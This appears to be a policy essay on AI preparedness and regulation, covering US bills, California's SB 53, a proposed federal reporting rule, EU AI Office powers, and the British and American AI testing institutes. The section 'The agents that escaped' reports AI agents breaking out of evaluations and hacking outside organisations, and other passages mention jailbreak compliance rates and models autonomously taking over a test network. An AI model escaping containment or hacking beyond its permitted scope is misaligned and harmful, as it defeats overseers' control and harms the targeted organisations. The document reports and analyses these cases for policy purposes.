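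Congress has considered bills that would put more of the readiness agenda into law. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that it would write existing federal programmes into law. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that it would extend a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. The draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. In exchange, states could not enforce laws on AI development for three years.

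This draft went further on audits than either state law, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one AI safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft was 269 pages long, so critics may have had several objections, but the freeze on state laws was probably the main one.

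Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are largely the measures that Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* writers agreed on. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that stronger state laws would survive. For example, if Congress required companies to report incidents within 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Some cases would still be hard to decide, such as whether a state law with faster reporting but lower penalties counts as stronger.

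Neither proposal has become law. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act by early January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is possible.

### What the public thinks

Opinion polls could help show whether the agreement extends beyond experts and legislators, but the survey that Bommasani and colleagues used offers little help. It asked 1,500 Californians in 2023, before any of these bills existed, how they felt about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In total, 48% were concerned (31% said they were worried and 17% pessimistic) and 38% were positive (27% optimistic and 11% excited).

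The figures don't show what people wanted the government to do. A worried person might want a ban on powerful AI, or only an office that collects incident reports. A useful poll would ask separately about testing, reporting and bans, and mention the possible cost of each, because people often support safety measures when the question doesn't mention cost.

### What the opponents objected to

SB 53's opponents were mostly trade associations. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless lawmakers amended it, while Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. Supporters included unions, children's groups, the University of California, Anthropic and AI safety organisations such as the AI Futures Project, which wants much stronger measures. The committee's list of supporters contains no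 free-market think tank. The bill therefore mainly divided industry groups from a coalition that already favoured regulation, and Ball is one of the few clear cases of a supporter from outside that coalition.

Most of the objections from the Chamber of Commerce and its two allies concerned details. They wanted a 60-day period to correct mistakes, more time to investigate incidents and better protection for trade secrets. They also wanted the law to cover risky models from smaller companies, citing DeepSeek and quoting the governor's own expert report in support. That would have widened the law, so their letter is hard to read as opposition to all government involvement. Even after 13 sets of concessions, none of them moved to support the bill, though the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

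Their letter, as the committee printed it, didn't complain about a patchwork of state laws, but Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 did. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but argued that AI was advancing too fast to wait for Congress. It also pointed out that the bill would legally require its competitors to adopt practices it already followed, so Anthropic gave up relatively little by supporting it.

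Lawmakers have also addressed much of the complaint that companies face a patchwork of state laws. New York copied many of California's definitions, both states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Companies that object only to conflicting state laws should therefore support a federal law with similar duties, but it is uncertain whether they will. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard, which suggests that the administration objects to more than the number of laws.

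Chamber of Progress objected to preparation itself. It argued that SB 53 would make companies spend time and money on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harm, and that the idea of a model escaping human control was too abstract to put into law. This is a forecast skeptic's objection, and better drafting wouldn't remove it. Some of its other complaints were weaker, such as the one about the burden on startups, since the law exempts companies that don't train frontier models and has much lighter requirements for those with revenue below $500 million.

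A regulation skeptic can object on broader grounds. In *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, an essay published by the free-market think tank American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2024) argued that all AI regulation raises free-speech problems under the First Amendment. He thought SB 1047 probably also violated limits on states' power to interfere with interstate trade. Rinehart also discussed the economic case for keeping options open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that caution can be worthwhile because it leaves more choices for later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later added that society loses the benefits while it waits.

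Rinehart concluded that governments should speed up AI and that, if advanced AI reduced deaths, society should accept even large existential risks. The harm done by waiting is a serious argument against rules that delay new models, as SB 1047's release ban might have done, but a much weaker one against hiring experts or collecting incident reports, which delay very little. The free-speech objection could still apply to laws that force companies to publish information, including SB 53.

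## Is collecting information from AI companies already regulation?

Winter and Bullock present readiness as an alternative to regulating, in which governments "prepare to regulate" while companies carry on much as before. But mandatory reporting is central to their plan, and it counts as regulation under the most common definition. This matters to regulation skeptics who support readiness because they don't consider it regulation.

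### Two definitions and four questions

On a narrow definition, regulation is a command from the state backed by a sanction, such as a fine. On a broad definition, it is any deliberate attempt to change how people or companies behave, including subsidies, official advice and league tables. Robert Baldwin, Martin Cave and Martin Lodge describe both in their textbook *Understanding Regulation*.

Some measures meet only one of the definitions. A national census fits the narrow definition better than the broad one. It is compulsory, and the US can fine people who refuse to answer, but its purpose is to count households rather than change their behavior. Voluntary safety advice fits the broad definition better, because officials want it to change conduct but can't punish anyone who ignores it.

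Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. They argue that a poor understanding of AI can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation now, because process rules produce the missing evidence. Their argument is close to the case for readiness, except that they openly call the measures regulation.

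It helps to ask whether each measure is compulsory, whether it carries a penalty, whether it changes what companies do, and whether it can stop a release.

| Measure | Compulsory? | Penalty? | Changes what companies do? | Can stop a release? | Regulation, narrowly defined? | Regulation, broadly defined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing by a government body | No | No | Sometimes, if the company fixes what testers find | No | No | Yes, if officials want safer models and not only knowledge |
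| Published safety frameworks | Only where a law requires them | Only where a law requires them | Probably somewhat | Only if the company's own framework would | Where a law requires them | Yes, if the government promotes them |
| Mandatory incident reports | Yes | Usually | Somewhat | No | Yes | Usually |
| Access on demand | Yes | Usually | Yes, since companies must keep records and admit testers | Not by itself | Yes | Usually |
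| Licensing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The narrow definition counts any compulsory measure as regulation, while the broad one counts nearly everything, except perhaps testing that officials do purely to learn. Neither separates access from licensing, which gives officials the power to keep a product off the market, and much of the political disagreement is about that power. The idea of a binding rule comes closer to separating them, because a company that reports honestly can still build and sell what it likes.

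Safety frameworks are a difficult case because laws like California's SB 53 require a company to write its own framework and penalize the company for not following it. If the framework commits the company to holding back any model that could help someone build a biological weapon, releasing such a model would break the law. A disclosure law can therefore stop a release, but only on terms that the company chose and can revise.

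### Disclosure can change conduct

Other industries offer better evidence than AI on whether disclosure changes what companies do. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a card in the window with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Inspectors had already been scoring kitchens, but few diners saw the scores. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the change in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), partly by comparing cities within the county that adopted the cards at different times. Inspection scores rose, and customers began to respond to them. Revenue rose by about 6% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also estimated that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

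The health result did not hold up when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader rechecked it with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so hospital admissions would have fallen anyway. Other southern Californian counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. The higher inspection scores are also ambiguous, since inspectors may hesitate to give a B when they know it will hurt the owner's business.

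Drinking water provides clearer evidence. In 1996 Congress required water suppliers to give customers an annual report on contaminants and any violations of the legal limits. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to customers, while smaller ones could use less direct methods. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead followed 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008). They estimated that the mailing requirement cut total violations at the larger suppliers by 30–44%, and the more severe health violations by 40–57%. The same legal limits applied to large and small suppliers, so publicity is the most likely cause.

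AI disclosure is probably weaker than the water reports, for two reasons. The water reports compared each supplier with a legal limit, but each AI company picks the thresholds in its own framework, so customers can't easily tell a good company from a bad one. The water reports were also public, whereas AI incident reports usually go to an agency in confidence and can influence a company only through what officials do next.

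Casper and colleagues also expect pressure from the courts. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because a plaintiff can later show the documents to a jury. If the law required companies to document risks, a company would have a reason to fix the dangers it recorded, since ignoring them would weaken its position after an accident. Courts could also compare a company's documents with those of its competitors. People who support disclosure for these reasons are supporting regulation in the broad sense, even if disclosure costs companies very little.

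### The American reporting rule

The clearest American test of this question is the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop the most capable general-purpose models, and from anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster. A president can't create such a duty without a statute, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information and reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

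Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regularly uses this power to survey industries. In January 2024 it sent a compulsory survey to the AI companies it had identified, and in September it proposed a rule to create a permanent reporting system (Federal Register 2024). The government collected its information through the January survey. Winter and Bullock attribute the collection to the proposed rule, but a proposed rule is not binding.

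A company would have had to report if it planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53. It would also have had to report a cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Running at that speed without a break, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days, so the second test covered anyone who could quickly train a model that met the first. Reporting had several steps:

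- The company emails BIS every quarter to describe any covered activity it plans for the next six months.
- BIS replies with questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
- If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct them. It has seven days to answer requests for clarification.
- A company that has stopped such work confirms this for seven quarters in a row, and can then stop writing.

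The questions would have covered how the company protected its training runs and model weights, who owned the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. BIS was interested in tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The list was open-ended, because the questions "may not be limited to" these topics, and that gives regulation skeptics more reason to worry than the quarterly email does.

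Winter and Bullock's estimate that about five companies would each send one email every few months leaves out most of the work. BIS expected the reporting system to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, and thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. If there were five, each would spend about 1,000 hours a year, or half of one person's job. That is much more work than sending a few emails, but still trivial for a company that can afford a training run that large.

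Reporting under the proposal would have been compulsory, and the Defense Production Act makes wilful refusal a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The proposal gave officials no power to stop a release. It would probably have changed companies' conduct little, since they had to report the results of their tests but didn't have to run any. BIS listed the proposal as a "significant regulatory action", a category of federal rule that requires White House review. That label means the government regarded its own reporting duty as regulation, though it doesn't show that the rule was burdensome.

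President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the government abandoned the proposal.

### Objections to the rule

Winter and Bullock report that some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis. Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to help the country supply its military, and the act doesn't mention AI safety. The Supreme Court had also made it riskier to read the act that broadly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required agencies to have clear permission from Congress before deciding questions of vast economic and political importance, and in *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

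BIS seems to have prepared for this objection, because its notice connected every question to defence. For example, an unreliable model could cause a fatal accident in military equipment, and the armed forces couldn't depend on a model that an enemy could tamper with. The statute's wording is broad, and surveys of industry are an established use of it. But permanent quarterly reports on whether a model can replicate itself differ considerably from a study of weapons suppliers, and no court ruled on whether the statute covers them before the order ended. Congress could remove the objection by passing a statute allowing them.

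A statute would not remove the free-speech objection. Rinehart raised it against AI regulation in general a month before BIS published its proposal. Two rulings that summer by the federal appeals court for the western states strengthened it against reporting requirements. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a California requirement that online businesses write reports on the risks their services posed to children. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In both cases the court thought the state was compelling companies to express opinions on contested matters.

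Since *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court has generally allowed the government to make businesses disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. The location of a computing cluster is that kind of fact. A company's judgement of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe is one of the most useful things it could report, but it looks more like an opinion, so a law requiring companies to report it may be harder to defend in court.

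The companies worried more about secrecy. According to Winter and Bullock, none of the AI companies the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea in their comments. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often, and stressed that the government had to store the answers securely. Under the Defense Production Act, officials may not publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. That doesn't protect it from theft, and an office holding the test results and security arrangements of every frontier developer would be an obvious target. BIS called the data "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. Winter and Bullock argue that an agency with years of practice will handle secrets better than one that starts in an emergency. That seems right, though it assumes there is no leak in the early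 years.

Casper and colleagues answer the objection about burden by arguing that documentation is generally far less burdensome than substantive rules, and that leading developers have publicly committed to the most demanding practices on their list, such as risk assessments. This reply is good but incomplete, because a practice takes more work under a legal duty, when lawyers check every sentence, than when a company adopts it voluntarily. Still, 5,000 hours of work a year would not noticeably delay a model.

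A better economic objection is that a company that has to report every test result but doesn't have to test can reduce its exposure by testing less. Casper and colleagues would close this gap by requiring risk assessments, including some by independent outsiders. But that requirement governs how a company develops AI, so it is a binding rule. A reporting duty limited to preparedness may therefore discourage the testing it depends on, at least among companies that don't already want to test.

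Casper and colleagues also consider the fear that reports will lead to stricter rules. They reply that this would happen only because policymakers found the information persuasive, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information about what it consumes. A regulation skeptic can reasonably answer that officials choose the questions. BIS planned to ask about dangers and security, but did not list the benefits people would lose if a model came out late. Evidence gathered this way may persuade people partly because it omits those benefits.

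### Europe's information powers

The European Union has gone much further than the US. Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions on 15 measures for gathering evidence about AI as of February 2025. The EU had nine fully in place and five partly in place. The US had one fully in place, a government AI institute, and two partial measures that depended on the stalled Commerce proposal. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists only China and the EU as having compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025.

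The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that officials can use in sequence. They can demand documents and information. If that isn't enough, they can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it, with access to the source code if necessary. If they find a breach or a serious risk, they can order the company to fix it, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

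The Commission can also fine companies that break the rules or refuse to hand over information. The maximum fine for large companies is 3% of worldwide turnover. Christoph calculates that this would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent.

| | Proposed US reporting rule (2024) | EU powers (since August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to answer | US companies and others above a computing threshold, at most about 15 | Companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU |
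| What officials can ask for | Plans, security measures and the results of tests the company has run | Documents, interviews with staff, and access to the model |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 and a year in prison, for wilful refusal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power over release | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

Under the EU's AI Act, developers must evaluate advanced models and assess their safeguards before placing them on the EU market (European Commission, 2026). This is not a licensing system, because developers don't have to wait for an official to approve the result, but the Commission can act against a model afterwards. On all four questions, this is regulation in the ordinary sense. The US proposal would have gathered information so that the government could learn about the industry, whereas the EU gathers it mainly to check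 whether companies are obeying existing rules.

Europe has also acquired legal authority faster than staff, whereas advocates of preparedness would build up staff first. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor companies as its powers began. Christoph cites a recommendation from the research group Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission doesn't expect its new centre for evaluating models to operate until 2027.

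The AI Office moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) that dozens of companies received requests. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advised clients to decide in advance who would answer such requests and to have lawyers check the replies for accuracy.

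So the powers are already changing what companies do, but this evidence is much weaker than the study of water suppliers. Companies have improved their paperwork, which may or may not make their models safer. Christoph draws a more hopeful lesson from the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. In the first year, the Commission fined none of the platforms in its early cases, but he thinks they took compliance more seriously once they saw officials asking for information.

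### The agents that escaped

The first hard case is AI agents that escaped their tests. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack came from one of its internal evaluations, and that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the case to argue that the US needs stronger information requirements. At the end of July Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. By then the European Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

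Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said publicly that the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she didn't name the companies (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

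The incidents happened during testing, which creates a legal difficulty that Zhang Ying explains in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The duties to evaluate models, report serious incidents and maintain security apply only to companies that do so. Read literally, these provisions may not cover a dangerous model that its developer has never released. Zhang adds that, according to safety experts who investigated, OpenAI staff saw unusual communications during tests in May but let training continue. A reporting duty that begins at release would come too late for such a warning.

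Other lawyers think the Act reaches further. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may cover models a company never publicly releases. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required a report of the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office, but may not require one next time. One possible difference is that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been released. An escape involving only an unreleased model would be a harder case for the Commission.

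Stanciuc (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, wrote that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter suggested that officials might treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would avoid part of the argument about the exemption.

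If the exemption does apply, the EU would, oddly, be able to recall models from sale but have no clear right to hear about a laboratory accident. California's much lighter SB 53 at least requires large developers to send regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But regulation skeptics can also point to the EU, where the AI Office went from accepting voluntary documents to being able to impose fines within about five months, because the officials who collect companies' answers can also punish those companies. Under the Commerce proposal, officials with the same answers would have needed some other legal power to restrict a model.

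## Can a government testing body stay a science body and not become a regulator?

The EU's AI Office collects information from AI companies and can also punish them. Britain and the United States kept those jobs apart. In November 2023 each set up an AI safety institute to test frontier models, and neither institute could restrict the models it tested. Three years later, neither has become a regulator. The American institute, now on its third name, has instead had trouble staying independent of the officials above it. They dismissed one director within days, and in June 2026 they reportedly told the institute to stop publishing its findings.

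### Testing by agreement

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small government team formed earlier in 2023. On 2 November, the science secretary told a House of Lords committee that the team would become a more permanent body (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The government launched the institute the same day, with partners including the US, Singapore and Google DeepMind (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". In the foreword, the government compared the release of ChatGPT to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that startled the West in 1957.

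The case for such a body resembles the case for preparedness. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, presented the new institutes as a response to the Collingridge dilemma. The dilemma is that nobody knows what a technology will do while it is young and easy to steer, and by the time its effects are clear it is hard to change. Testing can shorten the period of ignorance without anyone having to write rules first. The newsletter stressed that the British institute "is not a regulator and will not make government policy". But the institute's founding mission also included helping to enable AI governance, so ministers expected its results to inform rules that others might write.

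The US Commerce Department announced its own institute on 1 November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and standards and doesn't regulate industry. The institute helped carry out the same executive order that led to the proposed reporting rule. The Biden administration was therefore trying a voluntary approach and a compulsory one at the same time, through two offices of the same department, but only the testing body remained after the order ended.

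Neither institute can require companies to hand over models, so both rely on agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the companies agreed to supply versions with few or no safeguards. Testers want these versions to see what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

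Both institutes focus on whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Many of the British institute's cyber tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model must break into a deliberately flawed program and find a hidden piece of text. The institute has used 95 of them since 2023, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the hardest puzzles on average and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 solved one difficult puzzle, which required building a tool to decode a compiled program, in under 11 minutes for $1.73.

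The American institute has also compared models' general ability. When it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, it combined nine public benchmarks with PortBench, an internal test in which a model rewrites software tools in a different programming language.

The two bodies differ most in funding. The American one receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British one's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That puts the British budget at about $80 million, close to what Watney thinks the American body needs.

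| Late 2026 | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Cabinet Office | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Can demand a model from a company | No | No |
| Can block a release | No | No |
| Publishes its own findings on named models | Yes | No |

### New names

Britain renamed its institute first. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute and concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, which was mostly true because bias had never been its main subject. Critics still objected to the exclusion. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was deeply concerned that the government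 had explicitly ruled bias out.

The AI Security Institute's mission changed too, and it now aims "to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks. The new wording omits the aim of minimising surprise and the reference to governance, so on paper the institute has moved slightly further from regulation. It has also moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which is closer to the prime minister.

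The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025) announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said these standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had the power to censor or regulate anyone. Lutnick may have been thinking of Biden's AI policy as a whole, but his complaint suggests that a lack of legal power doesn't necessarily reassure a regulation skeptic.

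Much of the mandate that followed would have suited the old institute. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and help write voluntary standards. A week later, NIST (2025) confirmed in slides that CAISI would stay inside the agency.

| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Voluntary testing; work on cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Place in NIST; voluntary agreements; work on cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
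| Added | A team on criminal uses of AI, run with the Home Office | Tests of rival countries' AI; resistance to "burdensome" regulation abroad |
| Dropped or narrowed | Bias and freedom of speech | The word "safety"; a focus on "demonstrable risks" only |

Two of the American changes matter more than the name. The first is the "demonstrable risks" standard, which is reasonable for a regulator about to restrict someone but odd for a testing body, whose job is partly to find out which risks can be demonstrated. If officials had applied it strictly, they might have put off research on models escaping human control until some escaped, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in 2026. The second change gave CAISI the political job of representing American interests against foreign rules, so it has an interest in finding those rules unnecessary.

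NIST changed what it asked of its AI consortium's members well before it changed the consortium's name. It formed the group in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations that would help to develop tests. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had revised its agreement with members, removing mentions of AI safety and fairness and instead asking them to reduce "ideological bias". The consortium dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026.

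In the autumn of 2026, after the White House adopted "super intelligence" as its term for all AI, the American centre, CAISI, changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's general introduction to its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017), also has the new term as its title, although the page is years older than the policy.

Optimists can see all this as cover that kept a useful body alive. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that people had expected CAISI to pivot from safety to speeding up AI, yet it kept testing models and published an evaluation of DeepSeek. Pessimists can point out that its best-known public reports after the renaming were about Chinese models. In a September 2025 report, CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious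 requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. That finding is useful to anyone choosing a model, and it is also the one an administration competing with China would most like to publish.

The evidence up to May 2026 supports the optimists on the technical work, because both governments kept the scientists, the agreements and the main tests. It also supports the pessimists on priorities, because both governments changed which subjects the scientists could study, and the American government changed whose models they would criticise in public.

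### The American institute goes quiet

CAISI's position weakened quickly in 2026. In April, the government hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, as director and reportedly pushed him out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in early May and called independent measurement essential to understanding frontier AI.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The pause was to last while the government carried out an executive order that set up a separate, partly classified testing process. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some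 officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

The instruction came as officials worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and attackers could use a public report on which model hacks best. That is an argument for keeping some reports secret, but it hardly explains a pause on all of them. By publishing its DeepSeek findings, CAISI warned businesses about a product they might otherwise have bought, and it could have left dangerous details out of its reports, as the British institute does.

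Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on similar grounds. His letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), praised CAISI for showing the public how Chinese models compared with American ones. He wanted CAISI to work alongside the National Security Agency and publish its research where possible. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presents this as a way to keep America competitive. Budd reached the same conclusion as many people worried about AI, for quite different reasons.

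Fall resigned in July after about three months in the job, without a public explanation (Collins, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The White House later refused to release key documents about the framework to Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. It did so despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

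By early November the centre was still not publishing its research and still had no permanent leader, with the head of NIST serving as acting director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the government had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, because access that helps a body's budget also makes its conclusions easier to influence.

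Some of the work involving the centre has been made public. On 28 October the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 expert-written chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. Even when models recognised that a question might be dangerous, they still answered it in most cases, which surprised the lead researcher. Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

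This is useful work, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. But Scale announced the findings, and Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Scale's head of policy accepted that the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. As long as the centre can't publish its own analysis, the public hears the company's account instead. NIST itself has remained more open. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency was launching a programme to grade models in selected areas using data that only NIST holds.

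Congress has been friendlier to the centre than the White House has. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that on 25 June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to write the centre into law. The vote is good evidence that legislators with different views of AI can agree on a testing body, though they avoided the difficult question of how much to spend on it. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, a quarter of what Britain spends. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

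### What Britain publishes

The British institute kept publishing throughout. On 1 December 2026 it released *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on its hardest simulated company network. The two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did this at a median cost of $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

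The conditions favoured the models because the testers had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start. Still, the network was hardened and had no planted way in, so the models had to find real weaknesses. OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, and the institute concluded that its results supported the rating.

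Outside support of this kind is valuable because people have reasons to distrust a company's own rating. A company might rate a model too low to avoid the expense of stronger safeguards, or too high because a frightening model also seems impressive. A forecast skeptic who suspects AI companies of hype should take the British result more seriously than OpenAI's statement, because the institute doesn't sell the model.

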